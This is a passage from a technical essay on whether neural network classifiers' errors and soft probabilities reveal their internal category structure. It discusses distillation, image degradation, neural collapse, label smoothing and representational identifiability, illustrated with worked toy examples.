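Better accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because soft targets can help a student simply by discouraging overconfidence. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) tested this by replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes. These students were at least as accurate as distilled ones, but they did not become more similar to the teacher, particularly in their errors. Students copied the teacher's errors only when the soft targets contained its pattern of probabilities. Equal probabilities could not have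 taught Hinton's student to recognise a 3 either, because every image would have had the same target for that class.

This also makes a distilled network's confusions harder to interpret. If the network often labels cats as dogs, it may have learned this from its teacher as well as from the photographs.

### Harder images

Degrading the test images produces more errors without changing the network. Miller and Nicely added noise to speech and filtered it because listeners make few mistakes with clear speech. Whether the extra errors reveal the original similarities depends on how the degradation changes the representations.

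Suppose the cat and dog means are 6 apart, the cat and car means are 12 apart, and each class has a spread of 1. The network mistakes about one cat in 740 for a dog and practically none for a car. If noise raises the spread to 3 in every direction, about 16% of cats cross the boundary with dog and 2.3% cross the boundary with car. Cats were already closer to dogs than to cars, but the noise produces enough errors to measure the difference.

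Degradation that removes a particular feature can reverse which confusions are more common. In the toy network with two numbers in its last layer, the first number separates animals from vehicles and the second separates cat from dog. If the class means equal the weight vectors, the cat mean is 1 from the dog boundary and 2 from the car boundary. With a spread of 0.5, about 2.3% of cats cross the dog boundary and 0.003% cross the car boundary. If a filter shrinks the first number to a quarter of its value without changing the spread, 2.3% still cross the dog boundary, but 16% cross the car boundary. Judging by the errors, cats would now seem more like cars than like dogs, although the network's weights are the same.

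Trained networks have shown changes of this kind. In the greyscale test, GoogLeNet began to confuse food with tableware and cookware. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, heavy noise led networks to answer "bottle" or "dog" for most images. Errors on degraded images therefore show how the network groups categories using the information that is left, and it may group them differently in clear photographs.

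Researchers can check the similarities by degrading the images in several ways, each at several strengths. Similarities that appear with mild noise, mild blur and reduced contrast are unlikely to come from the loss of one feature. If the similarities change as soon as one answer begins to dominate, the results at stronger degradations probably reflect response bias. The soft probabilities on clear images provide another comparison that requires no degradation.

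### Neural collapse

Training can itself weaken the similarities that researchers hope to find. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies practically all of its training images correctly. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets and found that the last layer approached a simple arrangement, which they call neural collapse. It has four properties:

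1. The representations of all training images in a class converge on the class mean.
2. The class means become equally far from their common centre and equally far from one another.
3. The weight vector for each class points in the same direction as its class mean, measured from that centre.
4. The network chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, approaches −1/(*C* − 1). For cat, dog, car and truck, this is −1/3, and the means form a regular tetrahedron. The toy network's four weight vectors form a rectangle, with cat closer to dog than to car.

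In a fully collapsed network, a training image of a cat lies exactly at the cat mean, which is equally far from the other three means. Dog, car and truck therefore get the same score and probability. Changing the temperature cannot recover the similarity between cats and dogs, because equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. Papyan and colleagues conclude that the network does not tend to confuse any pair of classes more than any other.

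Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, compare this state to a perfectly diagonal confusion matrix. They found that several networks came close to their best accuracy on broad ImageNet categories early in training, while still learning the finer ones. They interpret collapse as the end of this process, when each class forms its own cluster and the last layer no longer reflects the broader categories.

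But these conclusions apply to the training images. Papyan and colleagues' networks reached about 99.6% accuracy on the ImageNet training images, but their final accuracy on test images was 50% to 64%. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the two sets separately and found that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. They also point out that collapse on the test set could hardly occur for every size of training set, because a network trained on ten images would then map every new image to the correct class mean and classify as well as any network could.

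Test images can therefore show similarities between classes even when the class means are equally far apart. Suppose the means are 4 apart and test cats vary only along the line between the cat and dog means, with a spread of 1. The network will call 2.3% of them dogs and none of them cars or trucks. These confusions come from the direction in which cats vary, which a table of distances between class means doesn't show.

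### What remains after collapse

Even the training images keep some structure in a network's last layer. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged in pairs, then recovered the original ten classes from its last layer. A linear probe trained on the recovered classes was over 93% accurate on test images, about as accurate as a network trained on all ten labels. The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

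This result concerns differences within a label. A second experiment by Yang and colleagues is more relevant to confusion matrices, which show similarities between labels. They randomly split each of the ten classes in two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Full collapse would put all 20 equally far apart. Early in training, the two halves of each original class had similar representations, and at the end they were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less clearly. The network had evidently kept some of the similarity between images it was trained to separate.

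The remaining structure depends on the images and the network. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from the two-wheelers. Randomly chosen superclasses gave clearer separation, presumably because their members had less in common. In the experiments with five merged labels, the fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

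*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) finds that similarity between labels can be temporary. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language with eight labels that combined two colours with four shapes, such as "red circle" and "red square". Each network received a specific colour, a specific shape and an identifying number, and had to predict the label. Nothing in the labels indicated which of them shared a colour or a shape.

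Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the representations were for every pair of training inputs, and compared the results with two predictions. The first was that similarity would depend on the number of shared attributes. The second, implied by neural collapse, was that only inputs with the same label would be similar. The match with the first prediction rose early in training and then fell, while the match with the second rose later, especially in larger networks. Similarity based on shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

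These were toy languages with 800 training examples, so the timing may be very different for photographs. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using an earlier copy of a network as a substitute for the finished one. The earlier copy makes more errors to study, but it may also represent similar classes as closer together than the finished network does.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) maps the connections in each layer separately for each class. Late in training, these maps varied more within a class, and the average maps of different classes moved further apart without becoming equally distant. This doesn't contradict the measurements by Papyan and colleagues, which describe last-layer representations, but it suggests that a network can show collapse in one description but not in others.

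### Label smoothing

A small change to the training targets can remove similarity information much more directly. Ordinary training gives the correct class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a share *α* of the target and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes:

*new target = (1 − α) × old target + α / K*

With ten classes and *α* = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matched these targets exactly would give every wrong class the same probability. For a photograph of a cat, training penalises the network for giving dog a higher probability than truck.

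Müller and colleagues found that this hardly affects accuracy:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 80.9% | 80.9% |

Label smoothing changed the representations a great deal. Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected the representations of their images onto the plane through the three classes' weight vectors. The training images formed broad clusters without smoothing, but with it the clusters were tight and lay near the corners of a regular triangle, much as they would after neural collapse.

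"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" also compares two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, with the tench, a fish. Without smoothing, there was a continuous range between the poodles and the tench, so one could estimate how much each poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing erased almost all of this information, so the network's probabilities revealed much less about what else each poodle resembled. But the two kinds of poodle remained hard to separate, even in the training set, so the network could still confuse them.

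Distillation is another way to test what smoothing loses. A teacher trained on handwritten digits without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Smoothing wasn't the only difference between the teachers, because the first used another method to prevent overfitting. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher, and sometimes did worse.

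Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" scores revealed about which of 600 training images the network had received. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing. Late in training, it was only slightly more than needed to tell which of the two classes an image belonged to.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but disputed that they are simply a loss. It found that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. For someone reading category structure, however, this is another change in apparent similarity that comes from the targets rather than the photographs.

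Label smoothing and distillation both use soft targets, and with enough data they can improve accuracy by similar amounts. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, distillation remained useful while label smoothing did not. The teacher's unequal probabilities therefore seem to supply information that matters most when there are few training images.

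Two networks with the same accuracy on the same classes can give very different impressions of how similar those classes are. If a network's soft probabilities are nearly equal for all wrong classes, the cause may be label smoothing or long training, so we can't conclude that the network never learned what the classes have in common. The most direct test would be to train one architecture on the same images with and without smoothing, then compare the soft probabilities and the confusions on new images. If only the probabilities changed, the confusions would be more reliable evidence, even though they are rare.

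Other training objectives can preserve structure that ordinary training tends to remove. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a network trained to match photographs of organisms with text giving their biological classification. After extensive training, its representations still showed variation within each species, in directions separate from the differences between species. Its training set had 952,000 classes, far more than the usual theory of collapse assumes. That many class means can be equally far apart only in a space with at least 951,999 dimensions. But related species share parts of their classification, so the text may partly explain any confusion between them.

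## Can networks with the same errors represent the categories differently?

Label smoothing changes how a network arranges the classes in its last layer while barely changing its accuracy. One can also rearrange the classes without changing any output, so two networks can make exactly the same errors and still represent the categories differently. Under some conditions, a network's outputs determine its last-layer representation, apart from certain harmless changes. But those conditions require much more detail about the outputs than a confusion matrix contains.

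### Changing the representation but not the outputs

Suppose a network has two classes and two numbers in its last layer. The class means are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two classes have these same vectors as their weight vectors. We now insert a linear layer that multiplies every last-layer representation by a matrix *Q* with rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 1). The first class mean stays at (1, 0) and the second moves to (0.9, 1). If *W* is the matrix with the weight vectors as its rows, and we multiply it by the inverse of *Q*, the scores become

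*(W Q⁻¹)(Q h) = W h*

which is what they were before. The new weight vectors are (1, −0.9) and (0, 1). At the second class mean, for instance, the first class still has a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the second still has a score of 1.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity between the two class means has risen from 0 to 0.9 / √1.81, or about 0.67. Every score is unchanged for every possible input, so the soft probabilities, the answers and the confusion matrix are unchanged too.

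With four classes, this method can change which classes are neighbours. In the toy network with weight vectors (2, 1) for cat, (2, −1) for dog, (−2, 1) for car and (−2, −1) for truck, suppose the class means equal the weight vectors. Cat is then 2 from dog and 4 from car. If we divide the first number in every representation by 4 and multiply the matching weights by 4, the outputs don't change. Cat is still 2 from dog, but it is now 1 from car. An algorithm that clustered the class means would now group cat with car, while one that clustered the errors would still group cat with dog.

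Distances measured relative to the spread within each class do not change. If the members of each class originally have a spread of 0.5 in every direction, dividing the first number by 4 also reduces their spread in that direction to 0.125. In both networks, the cat and car means are therefore eight spreads apart, and the cat and dog means are four spreads apart. Errors depend on distance relative to spread, so it makes sense to compare a confusion matrix with these distances rather than with ordinary distances or cosines.

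### Functional and representational similarity

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to compare networks. Measures of functional similarity compare their outputs, either the full class probabilities or only the chosen classes. Measures of representational similarity compare the activations that the same inputs produce at a given layer. If two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer of weights accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can have different representations and still produce the same outputs, as the example with *Q* shows.

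Outputs are easy to compare because the third output means "car" in both networks. The third neuron of a hidden layer may represent something different in each network, so before comparing hidden layers we must decide which differences to ignore. Nearly everyone ignores the order of the neurons. Many researchers also ignore rotations and reflections, which preserve distances and angles. Multiplying by an invertible matrix such as *Q* is a more drastic change because it generally changes both.

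Researchers disagree about whether to ignore that change as well. Klabunde and colleagues report that Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring it because a following linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training does not treat the representations before and after the change alike. They also pointed out that if a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, ignoring the change would make any two full-rank representations count as equivalent.

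The last objection matters for category structure because an invertible matrix can change which class means are close together. If ten class means are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, such a matrix can move them to any other ten linearly independent positions. A researcher who treats representations related by an invertible matrix as the same therefore can't say that the cat mean is closer to the dog mean than to the truck mean. Making that claim requires treating the original and transformed representations as different, even though no test of the outputs can separate them.

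### An elephant in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task. The network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W₁* to get the hidden representation, then multiplies the result by *W₂* to get the output. Only the product *W₂W₁* affects the output, so, as in the examples above, the hidden representation can change without changing the output. Some inputs may also vary in directions that are irrelevant to the task or never occur in the training data, which allows still more hidden representations.

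Braun and colleagues sort the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four families. The general family contains all of them, and each of the others also minimises the size of something, measured as a sum of squares:

| Family | What else it minimises | Does the task fix the similarities in the hidden layer? |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | the product *W₂W₁* | no |
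| Minimum representation-norm | the hidden representations and *W₂* | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | *W₁* and *W₂* | yes |

Braun and colleagues' main example has 16 items, including a pea, arranged in a hierarchy. The network receives a random vector for each item and must report which of 31 groups the item belongs to, such as living things, plants and vegetables. In one solution they constructed, the hidden activations of the 16 items together form a picture of an elephant, yet the network still solves the task. Its representational similarity matrix, the table of how similar the hidden representations are for every pair of items, has a clear structure that is unrelated to the hierarchy.

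In the two minimum-norm families, the training data determine the whole similarity matrix. In the first, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the second, the similarities depend on both the hierarchy and the similarities between the input vectors. The activations still look random in both families, because a rotation changes every activation without changing any similarity.

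We can calculate the similarities between the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the four items in Saxe's earlier theory of how networks learn broad distinctions first. If the inputs are linearly independent, the minimum representation-norm solution gives the canary a similarity (a dot product) of 0.59 with the salmon and 0.23 with each of the plants. Another solution pairs the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose, but all its outputs are still correct, including that the canary flies and the oak has bark.

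### Why a network might follow the task anyway

Noise in the weights can favour one representation over another. Suppose a network has a single hidden neuron and weights *w₁* and *w₂*, which must multiply to 1. If we add independent noise with a variance of *σ²* to each weight and give the network an input of 1, the expected squared error is

*σ² (w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴*

Weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as weights of 2 and 0.5, but the squares of the first pair sum to 2 and those of the second to 4.25. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, with suitably scaled noise in both layers, only the minimum representation-norm solutions have the lowest expected error.

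For the four items, the hidden representations and output weights have a combined size of about 12.8 when the canary is paired with the salmon, and at least 13.6 with the wrong pairs. The part of the error that depends on the solution is therefore about 6% larger with the wrong pairs, so noise favours the right pairs only slightly. In the first example with *Q*, the combined size of the class means and weight vectors rises by about 40%, from 4 to 5.62.

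Noise in the inputs has no such effect. The network with a single neuron multiplies it by *w₁w₂*, which is 1 in every solution. Performance on new data also depends only on this product, so good test accuracy doesn't imply a sensible arrangement of categories in these networks. Braun and colleagues show that some of the solutions with the lowest possible error on new data still have arbitrary hidden representations.

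They also let networks drift at random among solutions while the outputs on the training data stayed the same. A linear classifier fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working. In the general and least-squares families, the correlations between similarity matrices rose and fell unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. How well one hidden layer could linearly predict another depended more on which families the two solutions came from than on whether the networks computed the same function.

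### Checks in nonlinear networks

Image classifiers are not linear, and nobody has a complete description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero in place of any negative value. They then altered the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring the network to keep its answer for every training image.

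This check preserved the answers but not necessarily the soft probabilities, and the requirement did not cover test images. A confusion matrix from new images might therefore have changed. Other alterations avoid this problem because they leave the outputs exactly as they were:

- Multiply the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number.
- Add neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
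- Duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

A fourth alteration changes weights that only affect pixel patterns absent from the data, which preserves the outputs on those data but not on every possible image. Braun and colleagues made changes that preserved the outputs exactly, and the resulting similarity matrix no longer reflected the digits.

The results with noise largely matched the theory. Across networks trained from eight random starting points, noise in the weights raised the test error faster in networks with any of the three listed alterations than in the originals. Duplicated neurons were less sensitive because their noise partly averaged out. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with the fourth alteration. With almost no noise, none of the altered networks had a higher test error than the originals.

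The elephants show that such differences are possible, but not that they are common. The original MNIST network, trained from small random weights, had similarities that did reflect the digits, and Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may implicitly prefer solutions with small weights. That would fit Kang and Lin's finding that a tree built from one network's errors largely agreed with a tree built from its last-layer weights. Inferring representations from errors therefore also requires an assumption about training.

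### When the outputs fix the last layer

A representation is identifiable if the observed behaviour determines it, up to a stated set of harmless transformations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result of this kind for networks that end in softmax. If two networks give the same soft probabilities for every input, their last-layer representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. The networks can have different architectures, but their last-layer representations must have the same number of dimensions. They must also meet a diversity condition: both the representations and the classes' weight vectors must vary in every direction of the last layer.

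The toy network shows why this is true, because we can recover its whole representation *h* of an image from three probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of dog and cat is *h · (w_dog − w_cat)*, since the constants are equal. For the image with scores of 4, 3, 0 and −1, this log ratio is −1, and the difference between the two weight vectors is (0, −2), so the second number in *h* must be 0.5. The log ratio of car to cat is −4, and the difference between those weight vectors is (−4, 0), so the first number must be 1.

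But this calculation used the weights, which someone who sees only the outputs does not know. A second network with different weights would give similar equations, and their solution for each image would be a fixed linear function of the first network's solution. The matrix *Q* is one such function. Even identical soft probabilities on all inputs therefore do not determine the cosine between two class means, which could be 0 or 0.67.

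A linear map does preserve some relations. In the toy network, the step from dog to cat is the same as the step from truck to car, and the two steps remain equal under any invertible matrix. A linear probe that distinguishes animals from vehicles in one network also has an exact counterpart in the other. We can therefore establish these relations in the last layer from the outputs, but not ordinary distances.

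The diversity condition requires more classes than there are numbers in the last layer. As Nielsen and colleagues note, language models easily meet this requirement, because they choose among tens of thousands of words and word fragments but have only thousands of numbers in the last layer. Many image classifiers don't meet it, including a standard ResNet-50, which has 2,048 numbers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With ten classes, the soft probabilities depend on at most nine directions in the last layer, so two networks can have identical outputs while their last layers differ in every other direction and aren't related by any linear map.

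### When the outputs are nearly the same

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so Nielsen and colleagues asked whether nearly identical outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. They first measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs. For one input with probabilities *p* from one network and *q* from another, it is

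*KL = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)*

KL divergence is closely related to the usual training penalty, and it gives little weight to improbable classes. In Hinton's example, a network gives a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. If a second network reverses these two values, the KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.000007, even though the networks differ on which digit the 2 resembles more.

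Nielsen and colleagues use this weakness to construct pairs of networks. In the first network, the weight vectors all have the same length and point in different directions, and each input's representation lies closest to the direction of its class. In the second network, the classes trade places, and each class's weight vector moves along with its representations. Classes that were neighbours can end up far apart. Making the weight vectors longer makes both networks more certain of the same answers, without moving the representations:

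| Length of the weight vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 |
| 6 | 0.2230 |
| 9 | 0.0369 |
| 12 | 0.0055 |
| 15 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 |

The representations stayed almost completely unrelated. Their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear functions of each other, never rose above 0.001. So two networks can both fit their training data almost perfectly and still have quite different neighbours for each class.

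The construction depends on both networks being nearly certain of their answers. If some inputs varied enough to cross into a neighbouring region, the two networks would make different errors on them, because each class has different neighbours in each network. The result therefore applies mainly to accurate networks that give very confident answers. It does not show that two networks with many errors could have matching confusion matrices after their classes swap positions.

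### Trucks beside ships or beside horses

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained a ResNet18 several times on CIFAR-10, with only two numbers in the last layer so that they could plot the representations directly. Trucks were always next to automobiles, but they lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

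This is good evidence that similar performance does not guarantee the same neighbours. It is not an example of the same errors with different representations, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, larger than any value in the table above. Their confusion matrices may well have differed in the expected way, with more trucks labelled "ship" in one and "horse" in the other. Using two dimensions also makes such differences more likely, because ten clusters arranged around a centre have only two neighbours each, so a truck cluster can't be next to automobiles, ships and horses at once.

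### A distance that does suffice

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a distance that is sensitive to improbable classes. For each class, it rescales the log-probabilities from the two networks and measures how much the difference between them varies over inputs. It then makes a similar comparison across classes for each input in a chosen set. The distance is essentially the largest of these values. If it is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most *2Mε*, where *M* is how many numbers the last layer contains. Dissimilarity here runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that a linear map can remove.

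For the constructed pairs, this distance stayed at about 1.3 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero, so it correctly showed that the representations differed. But the guarantee is hard to use. With two numbers in the last layer, it applies only if the distance is below 0.25, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. With 512 numbers, the distance would have to be below 0.001.

Larger networks may come closer to meeting such conditions. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 neurons on an artificial task with points on a plane, using twenty random initializations for each width. The wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations. They also note that representations often seem robust to changes in data, architecture and training method, which their theory does not explain.

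*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance, the root mean square difference between the two networks' class scores, or logits, after centring the scores to sum to zero for each input. In the example of the handwritten 2, the scores for 3 and 7 each differ by 6.9, which makes the distance for that image about 9.8 even though the KL divergence is almost zero. If the average distance is small enough, the representations must be close to linear functions of each other.

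The KL divergence can provide the same guarantee only if every probability stays above some minimum. With 100 classes, that minimum can be at most 0.01, and even then the squared score distance could be up to 8,500 times the KL divergence. This factor grows quickly as the smallest probabilities shrink.

Nielsen and colleagues then tested both measures by distilling teacher networks into students. On an artificial task with seven classes, all students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. The mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.999 for students that matched its scores, but 0.58 for students trained to minimise the KL divergence. In one example, class 1 lay next to classes 2 and 6 in the teacher and in a student that matched its scores, but not in one trained with the KL divergence.

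The difference was also large for computer-generated images of birds. The teacher had learned to classify the images and to represent 33 attributes, such as crest colour, that a linear probe could read. Students trained with the KL divergence classified the images at least as well as the teacher, but probes on their last layers identified the attributes little better than chance (about 3%). Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept much more of this information.

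However, these experiments don't cleanly separate the two measures. On the artificial task and the bird images, the students that matched scores also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so some of their advantage may come from copying the teacher's outputs better by both measures. The mathematical construction is stronger evidence that a small KL divergence is not enough.

### What error counts leave out

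All these guarantees use the full soft probabilities. A confusion matrix contains much less information because it counts only the chosen classes. Suppose two networks each label 80 of 100 cats correctly and give the other 20 the same wrong labels. For the 80 correct cats, the second choice is always "dog" in one network and always "truck" in the other. The cat rows of their confusion matrices are identical, even though a typical cat has different neighbours in each network's last layer.

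This example is possible if the 20 misclassified cats are unusual, perhaps because of their backgrounds. It would be impossible if cats varied smoothly around a single mean, because the classes nearest to typical cats would then also collect most of the errors. Inferring representations from error counts therefore depends on an assumption about how the members of each class vary, and researchers can check it against the soft probabilities.

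Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence than matching errors that two networks represent the categories in the same way. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other 5 to 9 first, and then both trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other while both were at least 97% accurate, but their hidden representations still differed measurably.

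With 500 labelled images per digit, linear probes identified the digits about equally well from both networks in a pair. But the matched networks classified about 3% of the images differently. Since each misclassified at most 3%, a large share of their errors must have differed. The study shows that representations can depend on training order, but its networks matched in accuracy, not in their errors.

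### Earlier layers

Inferences about earlier layers are generally weaker, because later layers can compensate for a change in an earlier one. Nielsen and colleagues restrict their theory to the last layer and describe whether intermediate representations are identifiable as an open problem. So even if a confusion group matches how the last layer arranges the classes, it may reveal little about where in the network that arrangement arises.

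ReLU networks in which no layer is wider than the one before are an important exception. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates a theorem about them that Phuong and Lampert published in 2020. Apart from certain special cases, each such network has a bounded set of inputs such that any other network of the same architecture with the same outputs on that set can differ only in the order of its neurons and the scaling of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. This constrains every layer and rules out mixing neurons by a general matrix such as *Q*.

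Unlike the result for the last layer, the theorem compares only networks with the same architecture. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* uses a small example to show that the condition on width matters. A network with one input and two hidden neurons can compute 3*x* for positive *x* as *x* + 2*x* or as 1.5*x* + 1.5*x*, and no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one version into the other. The theorem doesn't cover the MNIST network with the elephants either, because that network has 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons.

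Even where the theorem applies, the rescaling it allows can change which classes are neighbours. Dividing one number by 4 brought the cat mean closer to the car mean than to the dog mean. The theorem also requires exact agreement on all the inputs in the set, while a confusion matrix shows only the chosen classes for a finite sample of images.

### Does the arrangement matter if the information is the same?

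One response is that these differences in arrangement don't matter if the same information is available. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the task that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the whole input that the other lacks. Two networks that assign the same class to every photograph could therefore be functionally similar even if only one represents the background.

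Almudévar and Ortega measure only the information in a representation that a chosen kind of predictor can use. On this view, whether two representations are similar depends on what the predictor can do. The original class means and the sheared ones differ for a predictor limited to rotations, because one pair is at right angles and the other is not, but they are equivalent for a predictor that can apply any linear map.

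Researchers measured functional similarity by stitching, which feeds one network's representation through a simple map into the later layers of another and checks how much accuracy remains. To count as functionally similar, two representations must stitch well in both directions, since one may contain everything in the other and more. They tested 58 trained networks and made 12,459 comparisons between layers. Stitching nearly always preserved accuracy when two representations were very similar, but it often did when they were dissimilar too, so similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function.

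They also took networks trained on CIFAR-100's 100 classes and compared them on two tasks, naming an image's class and naming which of 20 superclasses it belongs to. Functional similarity was almost always higher for the superclasses. The theory predicts this, because two representations with the same information about the classes must also have the same information about any groups of them. The result suggests that networks can make similar broad distinctions while differing on finer ones. All the networks were image classifiers, though, and each comparison was between networks of the same general type.

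This view has a clear advantage for interpreting a confusion matrix, because errors are direct evidence of which classes a network fails to separate, and multiplying by *Q* does not change that failure. It is therefore safer to claim that the network has too little usable information to separate these cats from dogs than to claim that it places the two class means close together.

But information alone doesn't determine how a network groups its classes. If the means of ten classes are linearly independent and the images cluster tightly around them, a linear probe can separate the classes under any of the 511 ways of dividing them into two groups. It could detect "cat or truck" as easily as "animal", and in a network that has reached neural collapse, no division would be easier to detect than another. In the toy network, by contrast, no straight line separates cats and trucks from dogs and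 cars. A probe's success at detecting a category is evidence of grouping only if it detects arbitrary categories less well.

The arrangement can also affect what the network learns next. When training adjusts the output weights after one image, the scores of another image change in proportion to the dot product of the two images' representations. In the first example, the dot product of the two class means is 0, so an update at the first mean leaves the scores at the second unchanged. After multiplication by *Q*, the dot product is 0.9, so the same kind of update changes the scores at both means. The two networks give identical outputs for every image, so no set of test images can reveal that their representations differ, but one more training step could reveal it by making their outputs differ.
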